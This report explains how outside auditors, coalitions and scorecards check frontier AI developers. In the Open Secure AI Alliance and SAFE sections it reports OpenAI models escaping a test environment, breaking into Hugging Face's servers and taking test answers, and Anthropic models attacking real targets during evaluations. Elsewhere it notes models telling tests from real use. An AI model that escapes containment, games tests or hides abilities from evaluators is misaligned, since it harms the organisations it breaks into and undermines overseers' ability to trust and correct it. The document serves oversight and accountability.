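# How outside groups audit and check frontier AI developers

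## Who checks frontier AI developers, and what there is to check

A frontier AI developer is a company, such as Anthropic, Google, Meta or OpenAI, that trains AI models at or near the highest current level of general capability. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) counts a system as frontier if it is no more than a year behind the best on broad capability tests, so the group of frontier developers changes as the technology advances. These companies test their own products for danger and largely choose how much of the results to publish. Nonprofit testers, university researchers, campaigners, smaller firms and government institutes try to check that work from outside. Most of the outside testers get only the access that any customer has.

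### From training data to internal use

A model is a very large network of simple computing units, and its weights are the numbers that set how strongly each unit acts on the next. During training, the model produces an output, an algorithm measures the error and adjusts the weights to reduce it, and the cycle repeats over billions or trillions of examples. The weights and the code to run them make up the working model, so anyone who copies both has the model.

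Developers start by gathering text, images and other material, much of it from the internet, and filtering out duplicates and harmful content. Pre-training, the first and largest round of training, then takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Building a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts. Outsiders see very little of this work. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on how much they disclose, and found training data and computing power among the subjects they disclosed least about. Companies can also disclose less over time. In 2024 AI21 Labs, one of the better scorers, gave figures for its computing and energy use, but in 2025 it did not.

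In post-training, the developer trains the model further on selected examples and gives it positive feedback for good answers. Developers also use post-training to get the model to refuse harmful requests. Throughout, they test the model for usefulness and for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a weapon. The public usually learns of these tests from a system card, a document that accompanies a new model and describes its behaviour and risks. Wan and colleagues found that companies tend to report their results but often give too little detail for others to repeat the tests. None of the 13 companies adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the test questions, so readers cannot tell whether a model worked out its answers or had memorised them.

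To release a model, the developer combines it with filters, tools and an interface. ChatGPT is one such product, and GPT-5 was one of the models behind it. Customers use these products through an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets other companies' software send requests and receive answers. The weights stay under the developer's control. Outsiders see this stage best because they can ask the product questions themselves. However, they cannot see how everyone else uses it, and companies frequently update a system without inviting outside testers back.

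Developers use versions of their models in-house that customers never see, sometimes well before release. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes how staff often work with "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, and how an internal system may have permission to read private code or launch training runs. Outsiders can learn about a public product from sources such as user complaints, academic studies and press reports, but they can learn about an internal system only if the company chooses to disclose something. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers one such system, an unreleased "Model 2", which in mid-July was the company's most capable model and was used only internally. This fits the forecast in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) that the most advanced systems will be used first inside the firms that build them.

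### Evaluation, verification, audit and access

An evaluation is any activity that measures what a model, system or organisation does. One example, described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, is a security competition in which an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. Verification is the narrower task of checking whether a specific claim is true or a commitment has been kept, such as whether a company used the amount of computing power it reported.

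In an audit, a qualified outside party systematically examines a developer against stated claims or standards and reaches a reasoned conclusion. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, did an early audit of a report by Anthropic on sabotage risk. The report argued that Anthropic's models posed no significant risk of autonomous actions that would contribute to a catastrophe. METR read the redacted and unredacted drafts, obtained further non-public evidence in writing and in conversation, and published its findings (METR, 2025). Brundage and colleagues count this among the first audits to reach the lowest of their four AI Assurance Levels, a scale of how much confidence an audit's conclusion deserves.

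How much an outsider can establish depends heavily on access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) defines types of access following software testing. A tester with black-box access sends inputs and studies the outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the inner workings, such as the activity of individual units or the probabilities behind each output. White-box access lets the tester see everything in the model, including its weights, and train it further. None of these covers the company's records, so the paper also defines "outside-the-box" access, which means information about how the developer built the system and uses it. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses "grey-box" differently, to mean access to a deployed system's logs and instructions without any of the model's internals. A company that advertises "grey-box testing"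 could mean either kind of access.

A developer can also give the public white-box access by releasing an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download even if everything else about it stays private. "Open-source AI" is a stricter term for a model released with the weights, code, data information and legal permissions that people need to study, change and share it. People disagree about how much a developer must release for a model to qualify as open source.

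### The company holds the evidence

The company that will sell a model also employs the people who judge whether it is safe enough to sell. Brundage and colleagues call this a structural conflict of interest, and describe pressure on safety teams to narrow their questions or sign off early to meet a launch date. Even honest staff can make mistakes, because close-knit teams tend to dismiss their own doubts. Similar problems have occurred in other industries, such as aviation, where regulators let Boeing certify too much of its own work before the 737 MAX crashes.

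Publishing everything would be unwise, because a full account of how a model might help to build a biological weapon is useful to someone who wants one, and a description of the safeguards is useful to someone trying to break them. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives both malicious use and commercial sensitivity as reasons for withholding information. Commercial sensitivity is harder for outsiders to assess, because they can't tell whether a redaction hides a trade secret or an embarrassing fact.

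Two METR documents from November 2026 show how this works in practice. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR was free to publish its broad conclusions and describe the important gaps. In the companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR also reported that much of the redacted material allowed several interpretations, so the disagreement need not reflect bad faith, though the public has no way to settle it.

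Brundage and colleagues conclude that qualified outsiders should see the confidential material and publish their conclusions, as financial auditors do. Some of these researchers work at organisations that do such assessments, including METR, and would gain from the arrangement. Their most direct evidence is that the British and American government institutes found safety problems when testing models before release, which developers then fixed. This is good evidence that outside testing can help, but it doesn't show how many problems the institutes missed. Audits also need standards to measure against, and those for frontier AI are still at an early stage.

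### Who does the checking, and what they want

Developers want customers and governments to trust them, but they don't want to give secrets to rivals. A good audit can help them win contracts, so they have some reason to cooperate. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reported a voluntary agreement with the White House on controls, audits and board oversight. The signatories have since set dates for it, but Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are also building their own body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, to coordinate testing and incident reporting. They describe it as modelled on the American financial industry's self-regulator. Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, objects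 that the financial body works only because a government agency oversees it, and that the new body has no such overseer.

Independent evaluators need the companies' goodwill to get access and the freedom to publish. METR lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as past partners that have given it access and tokens, the units in which developers meter use of a model. Some evaluators are businesses; Anthropic works with the consultancy Accenture as well as the nonprofit SecureBio. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, criticized what the headline calls a "giant loophole" in the White House deal. Desai may well be right, but has a commercial interest in the issue as the head of a firm that sells accredited AI assurance.

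Advocacy groups want checks that a company cannot decline. For example, the newsletter article *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* urged Congress to make third-party evaluation mandatory. Austin cites a poll in which 86% of Americans supported independent safety standards even if they slowed AI development, though that support doesn't settle who should write the standards.

Audits help some startups and burden others. A startup that builds a product on a frontier model takes on the model's faults without being able to inspect them, so it benefits from an audit it could not have done itself, and perhaps from cheaper insurance. A startup that trains a competing model has to worry about the cost of audits, because a small firm has less revenue to spread it over.

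Open-source foundations, such as the Open Source Initiative, want people to be free to study, modify and share AI technology. Companies that host open models also want tests that others can rerun. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the model-sharing company Hugging Face, thinks expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

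Government testing institutes want to know what a model can do before the public gets it. The two most relevant here are the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Brundage and colleagues doubt that governments could do all the auditing themselves, because governments struggle to hire and keep enough specialists and to keep pace with the industry. They want governments to set the rules for private auditors and punish negligent ones.

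### Four routes to the evidence

The easiest way to check developers is to read what they disclose. In 2025, twelve companies published or updated a safety framework, a document that states which severe risks a developer tests for and what it will do about them. A careful reader can find omissions, broken promises and contradictions, and compare companies, but cannot establish from the documents alone whether the statements are true. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires developers to send the state confidential summaries of risks from internal use, but Kwon and Casper note that it does not require the underlying test data and creates no mechanism for independent verification. Better disclosure would still help. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes that developers report on the capabilities, usage,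 safety measures and governance of the models they run in-house.

Testing the released product produces evidence that the company did not write. Such tests are also easy to repeat at scale, which is one reason *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for any audit. The paper also argues that the results are sure to match how the system behaves in practice. That claim is now harder to support. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, which could hide dangerous abilities. A clean result is therefore much weaker evidence than a failure, which proves that the problem exists. Tests of a released product also provide no direct evidence about an unreleased model.

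Auditors working inside a company can get access to unreleased models, company records and staff, but the value of an audit depends on its terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, was based on a single internal document, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave the evaluators access to their most capable internal models. None of the four could block the final report, but each could have withdrawn beforehand without its withdrawal being announced. By October 2026, six METR employees were working in Anthropic's offices with access similar to that of its staff. If the terms are good, an audit can establish whether a company's claims are accurate, at least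 for the period and systems examined, though everyone else has to trust the auditors.

Publishing a model's weights removes that need for trust, because any sceptic can download them and repeat the work with white-box access, without asking permission. The findings apply only to that model, not to the developer's closed systems or its conduct, and a developer that publishes weights may still disclose little else. Among companies with open flagship models in the index by Wan and colleagues, IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81 out of 100, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 30. Release also cannot be undone. It makes safeguards easier for users to remove, and the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) warns that modified versions become hard to trace once they spread.

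### Timeline, 2023 to 2026

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Researchers publish the first Foundation Model Transparency Index | Wan and colleagues |
| August 2025 | EU obligations for general-purpose AI models take effect | Kwon and Casper |
| September 2025 | California's governor signs SB 53 | Kwon and Casper |
| October 2025 | METR publishes its review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report | METR |
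| September 2026 | Six companies sign the voluntary White House accord | Mascellino |
| December 2026 | The six agree to hire external auditors by the end of the month | Stan |

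## Forming a coalition and judging whom it speaks for

Few organisations can check a frontier developer on their own. The work takes technical staff, money and enough political influence to make a company respond, so groups often pool these in a coalition. The founders must decide who can join, who pays, how the group reaches decisions and what it will do. Their choices affect how much the coalition can find out and how freely it can criticise the people who fund it.

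### Members, money and roles

Technology companies bring engineers, computing power and first-hand knowledge of how AI systems fail to a coalition. But a coalition that relies on them may avoid conclusions that would hurt their sales. Charities and unions have less to lose by criticising a developer, but may lack the expertise to judge its technical claims.

Industry bodies usually charge dues, and the largest payers often get the most say. At the Agentic AI Foundation, which promotes open-source software for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision), the top tier costs $350,000 and guarantees a seat on the governing board. Only eight members can hold that tier, and associate members get neither a vote nor a seat. The Coalition for Secure AI, also an industry body, charges premier members $70,000 a year but academic bodies only $1,300. Public-interest coalitions tend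 to rely on grants, which create a similar dependence because a foundation can end a grant as easily as a company can stop paying dues.

If a coalition's decisions require every member's consent, any member company can block criticism of itself. A majority vote lets the group overrule a funder, who may then leave and withdraw its funding. Whatever the rule, a member should not vote on findings about its own products.

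A coalition can publicise AI companies' failures, write standards, audit the companies, build alternatives to their products, or sue them. Some of these jobs conflict. A company is unlikely to open its confidential records to an auditor that might sue it, and a watchdog that builds a rival product gains when the developer it watches looks bad. Companies that write a standard have a reason to choose requirements that their own products already meet. The Appia Foundation, announced in June by the Linux Foundation (2026), a nonprofit that hosts shared software projects, faces this problem. It will provide criteria for testing and auditing AI systems, and its supporters include OpenAI, Google and Microsoft. These companies' knowledge of the systems is a good reason to consult them, but a weaker reason to let them settle the criteria.

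### Two industry coalitions for open AI

IBM and Meta launched the AI Alliance in 2023 with more than 50 founding members and collaborators, among them chipmakers, universities and Hugging Face. They promised evaluation standards, safety tools and public education. ITPro's *Meta and IBM launch new AI alliance, but where's Google and Microsoft?* noted that Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI were not members. All but Amazon had joined another industry group, the Frontier Model Forum, earlier that year.

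In June 2025 the AI Alliance (2025) split into a research and education charity and a trade association. IBM's Anthony Annunziata and a representative of Meta were to chair both. The AI Alliance's *Leadership* page now lists Annunziata as the charity's chairman and the association's only board member, and lists nobody from Meta on either board. The alliance still counts Meta among its more than 200 member organisations.

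The charity's working groups produce open-source tools, data and evaluations, while the association lobbies. On its AI Alliance membership page, the association warns that regulation could "significantly block open source AI models", and dues pay for a publicity campaign and briefings to Congress. Platinum members get a seat on the policy steering committee and gold members vote for it. Silver members and startups get neither a seat nor a vote, although they can join working groups and attend events.

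Many members would profit from wider use of open models. AMD, Intel and Dell sell hardware to run them, and IBM sells software and services to businesses that adopt them. Meta's interest in openness had a commercial limit from the start. As ITPro noted, any firm with more than 700 million monthly users needed Meta's permission to use its Llama 2 model, so the largest potential rivals could not use it freely.

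Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, launched the Open Secure AI Alliance on 27 July 2026. Six days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had escaped a restricted test environment, broken into Hugging Face's servers and taken the answers to the test. According to Nvidia's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance*, closed AI tools could not distinguish Hugging Face's investigators from attackers and blocked their analysis, so Hugging Face ran an open-weight model, GLM 5.2, on its own machines. Investigators used it to examine more than 17,000 actions and contain the intrusion.

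Nvidia argued from the incident that governments should treat open models as defensive assets and avoid blanket restrictions on them. The same month, Microsoft circulated a letter in favour of open weights, and Red Hat signed it. The incident is good evidence that defenders sometimes need a model that no supplier can switch off or restrict. But it is one case, and closed developers could also respond by giving verified defenders fuller access.

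The alliance began with a few dozen members and had more than 120 by early August, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026). So far, members have mostly contributed their own security tools. Nvidia's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency* lists Garak, the company's scanner for weaknesses in language models, and PyRIT, a Microsoft toolkit for automating attacks on AI systems to find their faults. Anyone can inspect and use these tools, including people who test frontier developers.

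Nvidia gains customers when more organisations run their own models, because they need chips to do it. Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* makes a related point, welcoming competition in "chips, applications, and services" as well as in models. Nvidia later announced, on 3 September, that it would acquire Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. Axios' *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal* (2026) described the deal as placing Nvidia at the centre of the open-source movement.

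One day before that announcement, Nvidia had handed the alliance to the Linux Foundation. In *NVIDIA’s Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation*, the journalist Vaughan-Nichols (2026) welcomed the change, having found it "a little troubling" that one company largely directed the group. The move should make it harder for Nvidia to favour itself over other suppliers. It does less for people outside the industry, because vendors could still hold most of the votes even if the alliance treats them all equally.

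OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not join. The Stack reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he was worried about people turning open-weight models into weapons and called for mandatory safety testing of all models. Amodei also has a commercial interest, because Anthropic sells access to closed models, which compete with open ones.

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and campaigns for open and trustworthy AI, was one of the Open Secure AI Alliance's inaugural partners. Its former head of research and innovation, Rebecca Weiss, sits on the board of the AI Alliance's charity. A nonprofit owns Mozilla, so it has no shareholders to enrich, but its browser competes with Google's and Microsoft's, and it would benefit from AI that neither company controls. Mozilla's name gives the Open Secure AI Alliance some public-interest credibility, but being listed among more than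 100 partners is poor evidence of influence over what the alliance does.

### The SAFE guidelines

The alliance's most direct attempt to check AI companies is a draft scheme called the Shared AI Findings Exchange, or SAFE. Contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia and Red Hat led the drafting and modeled the scheme on NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects confidential reports of aviation incidents so that the whole industry can learn from them. The Linux Foundation opened the draft for comment in *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026).

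Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) sets out members' proposed duties. A member would have to report any incident in which its AI system accessed someone else's system without authorisation or breached confidential information. It would also report certain near misses, and any agent that kept probing a live target after the operator suspected the activity was unauthorised. The member would warn affected organisations as soon as possible and send SAFE a confidential report within four business days. A preliminary public account would follow within 30 days "when appropriate", and an update on repairs within 90. Members would have to keep the evidence, including the agent's instructions, its actions and the credentials it used.

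A company could not avoid reporting by explaining that its model believed it was in a simulation. This matters because the recent incidents began as tests. OpenAI's disclosure prompted the alliance's launch, and four days later Anthropic reported that three of its models had attacked real targets during evaluations that a configuration error had left connected to the internet.

SAFE's analysts would look for failures that recur across companies and recommend ways to prevent them. THE Journal's *Open Secure AI Alliance Moving Under Linux Foundation* (2026) gives examples from the draft, such as blocking an agent's network access by default and stopping it automatically when the limits of its task are unclear. Reviewers would also ask whether a cloud or evaluation supplier had undermined a safeguard the developer relied on.

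The scheme's largest weakness is its membership. The drafters intend it for closed systems as well as open ones, but it would bind only those who join, and the two companies whose accidents showed why it was needed had not joined the alliance. SAFE also would not legally protect a company that discloses something damaging. Julien Soriano, a security executive at Nvidia, told Axios there had been "very little pushback", which is encouraging but comes from a sponsor of the plan. Government agencies could attend only as "non-controlling observers", and the drafters want SAFE to focus on learning rather than enforcement. That may encourage honest reports, but it leaves SAFE with little power over a member that hides an incident.

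SAFE also illustrates the conflict between writing standards and selling products. It could publish reference configurations for securing agents, and its drafters make software for this. For example, Nvidia's OpenShell restricts what an agent can see and do, and Cisco's DefenseClaw runs on top of it. The draft has sensible protections against favouritism: independent governance, recommendations based on incident evidence, and a rule that no single vendor may control the findings. Outsiders will have more reason to trust SAFE if it ever recommends a control that one of the drafters' own products lacks.

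### The Pro-Human AI Coalition

The Pro-Human AI Coalition is based on distrust of the largest AI companies. It includes more than 50 organisations on four continents, among them Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, the AI Whistleblowers Initiative and the Atlantic Council. Its steering committee consists of the Quebec research institute Mila, Omidyar Network, Ergo Impact, the Future of Life Institute and Project Liberty. Three of the coalition's co-founders are from the last three organisations.

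The coalition plans to coordinate policy campaigns, work with governments outside the United States and China, develop persuasive messages and create demand for better AI products. It also wants to design a "Pro-Human AI stack", meaning the layers of technology needed for AI systems that are safe, open and fair.

The coalition's members could gain influence and grants, though not chip sales. Omidyar Network is one of the foundations behind Humanity AI, a $500 million effort to curb AI developers' influence, according to Pollard, who covers philanthropy for the Associated Press. If the coalition promotes its own planned technology while campaigning against existing systems, it will also be competing with the developers it monitors.

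Criticism of the AI industry can attract a wide range of groups. In March 2026 the Future of Life Institute, the organisation of one of the coalition's co-founders, ran a separate Pro-Human AI Declaration. Its supporters included the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders and Progressive Democrats of America. Endorsing the declaration's principles does not make these groups members of the coalition or give them a say in the coalition's decisions.

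### The campaign over OpenAI's restructuring

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit whose legal purpose was to ensure that artificial general intelligence "benefits all of humanity". The nonprofit later owned and governed a for-profit arm. In 2024 the company planned to convert to a for-profit corporation. It said this would let it raise money on conventional terms, as its competitors did.

Charity law gave outsiders a way to challenge the plan. Fortune explained that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, oversees the use of charitable assets in the state, and that Delaware's attorney general had a say because OpenAI had incorporated the nonprofit there. Bonta's office had already asked OpenAI what its assets were worth and how it would transfer them, in a letter of 6 December 2024 whose details The Markup (2025) obtained. The deputy attorney general who wrote it cited clauses in the company's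 articles of incorporation under which, in the deputy's words, its assets are "irrevocably dedicated to its charitable purpose".

EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of California charities, foundations and labour groups, wanted Bonta to go further. In the San Francisco Foundation's *Coalition Requests Attorney General Action to Protect OpenAI’s Charitable Assets*, it asked for an investigation and a guarantee that OpenAI's charitable assets would be properly valued and kept for public benefit. Its precedent was the conversion of nonprofit health insurers such as Blue Cross of California, which left the charitable money with independent foundations. The coalition did not object to profit itself. "We are not opposed to any conversion", Fred Blackwell, head of the San Francisco Foundation, said in KQED's *Calls Grow for OpenAI to Make Good on Its Promises*. OpenAI's spokesman replied that the board intended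 to strengthen the nonprofit.

In April 2025 the coalition filed a formal petition, which obliged Bonta to respond, according to Bloomberg Law's *Block OpenAI For-Profit Conversion, California Petitioners Urge* (2025). The petitioners asked him to halt the conversion until the state had calculated the full market value of the nonprofit's assets and directed OpenAI to transfer that value to independent nonprofits. In San Francisco Foundation's *Calling on California Attorney General to protect OpenAI charitable assets*, Blackwell put the assets at more than $300 billion. Investors then valued the whole company at roughly that amount, so his figure would have left little of its value for them.

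Two weeks later, a separate group that included former OpenAI employees, legal experts and AI researchers wrote to both attorneys general. They argued that the restructuring threatened the original charitable mission, according to The Digital Insider's *Coalition opposes OpenAI shift from nonprofit roots*. They objected to the restructuring itself, whereas EyesOnOpenAI could have accepted a conversion at a fair price that resulted in an independent charity.

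OpenAI soon changed its plan and said the nonprofit would keep control of the business, but Blackwell was unconvinced. According to the San Francisco Foundation's *News Round-Up*, the coalition complained that the nonprofit would still lack independence from profit-seeking. OpenAI's lawyers defended the new plan in a letter to Bonta that also attacked its critics. Later in 2025, while Elon Musk was suing it, OpenAI subpoenaed several nonprofits that had opposed the restructuring. It said it wanted to know whether Musk was funding them, and some recipients called the demands intimidation.

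Both attorneys general allowed a revised restructuring in October 2025. The for-profit arm became a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept a committee that oversees safety and the power to appoint and remove the corporation's directors. It also received a stake of about 26% in the corporation, then worth around $130 billion. OpenAI made further commitments to California in a memorandum of understanding.

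The critics won continued nonprofit control, at least on paper, and a very large charitable endowment. EyesOnOpenAI did not get its main demand, to move the assets to an independent body. In an article carried by LAist, Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation said there were "a bazillion conflicts of interest", and a former OpenAI employee wanted the safety committee to have more independence. According to Longterm Wiki's *OpenAI Restructure*, the coalition saw the outcome as partial progress but still had doubts about independence and the valuation.

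It is hard to say how much of this the coalition achieved, because Bonta's office had begun its inquiry before the petition, and OpenAI also faced Musk's lawsuit and the former employees' letter. The campaign probably did most to keep attention on the value of the assets, its particular concern.

EyesOnOpenAI has continued to press Bonta since the deal. In a letter publicised by the Economic Security Project, it asked for an independent valuation before OpenAI sells shares to the public, and for a review of whether the foundation was keeping its commitments. Another letter concerned Cerebras, a chipmaker that does business with OpenAI. Cerebras's share-offering documents showed that Sam Altman and other current and former OpenAI leaders held stakes in the company. ArcaMax reports that the coalition called this "evidence of self-dealing" and cited the California law on such transactions. The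 disclosures establish a financial interest, but whether OpenAI broke the law also depends on how it approved its deals with Cerebras.

The campaigners also had an interest in the outcome. Many are charities or foundations, and an independent nonprofit with billions of dollars to spend in the public interest might fund them or people they serve. This does not weaken their legal argument, which rests on OpenAI's own founding documents.

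### A test for claims to represent the public

Coalitions with opposed aims often claim to speak for the same people. The AI Alliance's trade association promises "opportunity for all", while the Pro-Human AI Coalition's slogan is "Big AI has lobbyists. Humanity has a Coalition." To judge such claims, it helps to ask who can join, who pays, who can overrule the funders, and whether the coalition has ever publicly criticised one of its members. The last question is especially useful because a coalition can write good rules and never apply them.

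The AI Alliance's association speaks for an industry, as trade associations normally do. It is open to companies of all sizes and to "industry-aligned non-profits", a phrase that leaves little room for the industry's critics. Its members fund it, and those who pay most control the policy committee, so startups and nonprofits in the lower tiers have no clear way to overrule them. In the transparency index by Wan and colleagues, Meta was among the low-scoring developers of open models, while IBM, the alliance's other founder, was among the high-scoring ones. This gave the association a good opportunity to criticise a member, but the alliance's accounts of its own work include no such criticism.

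The Pro-Human AI Coalition has a wider mix of members, but its home page gives a contact link and no terms for joining. Omidyar Network, which funds work in this field, sits on the steering committee, and the page describes no way for other members to outvote that committee. The coalition's criticism of "Big AI" is weak evidence of independence, since most of its members build no frontier models. A public disagreement with a funder, or a frank account of faults in the technology it plans to build, would be stronger evidence. Its views may well be popular, as most Americans supported independent safety standards in the poll that Austin cited, but that does not make the coalition accountable to the public.

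EyesOnOpenAI is a coalition of charities and community groups that nobody elected. It asked California's elected attorney general, Rob Bonta, to enforce an existing duty, so he could judge the request on the law without first deciding whether the coalition represented Californians.

A coalition that fails all four questions can still be right. Nvidia would sell more chips if governments protected open models, but Hugging Face's investigators did need an open model in July. Restricting those models would reduce competition for Amodei's company, and criminals may still use them as he fears. A group's interest in the outcome is a reason to check its evidence and look for facts it may have left out. It also matters when a government assigns committee seats, because a trade association should not fill the seat reserved for the public.

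## Scoring what developers disclose and promise

Even a small charity has the resources to read what a developer publishes, but it is hard to turn hundreds of pages into a judgement that other people can test. Most groups use a scorecard. They ask the same questions about every company and record an answer to each, with a reason.

### From documents to scores

The scorer first collects what the company has published about safety: its safety framework, system cards, usage and whistleblowing policies, and public pledges. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists published frameworks and is a good place to start. The scorer then decides which documents to count. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) at SaferAI, an AI risk management nonprofit, counted only frameworks. They argue that a framework commits a company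 to continuing practices, whereas a system card may describe something it did once. Counting everything gives a fuller picture but favours companies that publish a lot.

Dated copies of developers' documents matter because companies revise them, and the final version alone doesn't show what was removed. xAI's draft framework, for example, set specific capability thresholds. In July 2025 the company released Grok 4, which exceeded those thresholds on cybersecurity tests. The final framework, published in August, no longer contained the thresholds.

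Next, the scorer turns each promise into a yes-or-no question. xAI had promised to share its evaluation results, so one question could be whether it published a system card when it released Grok 4. According to Stelling and colleagues, it did not. The question needs notes on what counts as a "yes", or two scorers will read it differently. Some promises are too vague to turn into a yes-or-no question. Google DeepMind's framework contains phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary", and nothing the company did could break such a promise. SaferAI's scorers give such wording lower marks than a firm commitment.

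Ideally, two people score each question separately and discuss their disagreements. The company then sees the draft and can point to documents the scorers missed. Finally, the group publishes its evidence along with the scores. SaferAI published a quotation, a score and its reasoning for each of 780 combinations of company and criterion, so readers who disagree with a score can see exactly where their judgment differs.

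### The main scorecards

Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index has appeared three times since October 2023. The 2025 edition has 100 yes-or-no indicators: 34 on what goes into a model, such as data and computing power, 30 on the model itself, and 36 on how people use it. Seven companies wrote their own reports, and Wan and colleagues compiled reports on the other six with help from an AI agent that searched for documents. Two team members independently scored every indicator, agreeing 89.4% of the time and settling the other 138 cases by discussion.

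The companies had a week to send a first response, and many then argued their case by email and in meetings. Their replies raised scores by 9.71 points on average, almost a quarter of the final average score. Some of that increase came from new or clearer disclosures, so a company that ignores the process will probably score lower.

The average score was 37 out of 100 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 40.69 in 2025. IBM scored 95 in 2025, the highest in the index's history, while Writer scored 72, AI21 Labs 66, and xAI and Midjourney 14 each. Companies did best on protections for people who build on their models (75%), release practices (69%) and acceptable-use policies (69%). They did worst on training data properties (15%), usage data (25%) and computing power (26%). Companies have ordinary commercial and legal reasons to publish the material in the high-scoring areas, but copyright lawsuits give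 them a reason to withhold details of their training data.

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter limits on AI, relies on expert judgement instead. For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), staff gathered evidence on nine companies under 37 indicators in six domains, and sent each company a survey. Seven outside reviewers then gave letter grades in the domains they knew best, and could weight the indicators within a domain as they saw fit. The institute averaged the reviewers' grades for each domain, then averaged the domain grades.

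Anthropic came first in the Summer 2026 edition with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C and Meta with a D+. The Chinese developers Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud received a D-, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Grades were lowest for existential safety, which covers plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities, and no developer scored above a D+ in that category.

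Some of the institute's choices are open to criticism. It keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential, so outsiders cannot see how much the experts disagreed. It gives companies credit for answering its own survey. It also gives them credit for endorsing an October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until there is scientific consensus that it would be safe, a proposal that a careful developer could reasonably reject.

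SaferAI's ratings are narrower and more detailed. Stelling and colleagues assessed twelve safety frameworks against 65 criteria, most of them adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored 34%, OpenAI 33% and the median company 18%, with Cohere last at 8%. The low scores partly reflect a demanding standard that no AI company was trying to meet. However, most companies could do much better by copying each other, since a framework that combined the best of the twelve on each criterion would score 51%.

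The frameworks scored lowest on risk analysis, which includes stating how much risk the company will accept and which measurements would lead it to act. No company scored above 28% in this category. SaferAI helped G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, write its framework, which came third. SaferAI disclosed this, and readers can check its reasoning, but its involvement is still a good reason to look closely at G42's score. The scores also go out of date quickly. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the framework that had scored 34%, and SaferAI updated its ratings in July.

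The World Benchmarking Alliance, a nonprofit that ranks large companies on social and environmental goals, pressures companies through their shareholders. It organized a coalition of investors that asks technology companies to publish ethical AI principles and explain how they apply them. Investors can question a board or vote against its directors, which a university team cannot do. But investors have the most power over companies listed on a stock exchange, and a company can meet a request for principles without changing how it builds anything.

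### How weights change a ranking

Scorecards can rank the same companies differently. SaferAI placed Meta ahead of Google DeepMind, by 21% to 20%, while the Future of Life Institute's reviewers put Google DeepMind well ahead. Stelling and colleagues explain that they counted only commitments in the companies' frameworks, and that Meta's framework was more explicit about how a model could cause a catastrophe. The institute also considers other factors, such as safety research.

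A ranking can change depending on how scores are combined, even when the evidence stays the same. SaferAI gives equal weight to four parts of a framework: risk identification, risk analysis, risk treatment (the safeguards a company will use) and governance (who is responsible for decisions). The table shows its published scores for Anthropic and OpenAI, with two ways of combining them.

| Part of the framework | Anthropic | OpenAI |
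|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 26% | 32% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 21% | 28% |
| Risk treatment | 41% | 38% |
| Risk governance | 49% | 35% |
| **Total with 25% weight on each** | **34.25%** | **33.25%** |
| **Total with 40% on identification, 20% on each of the others** | **32.6%** | **33.0%** |

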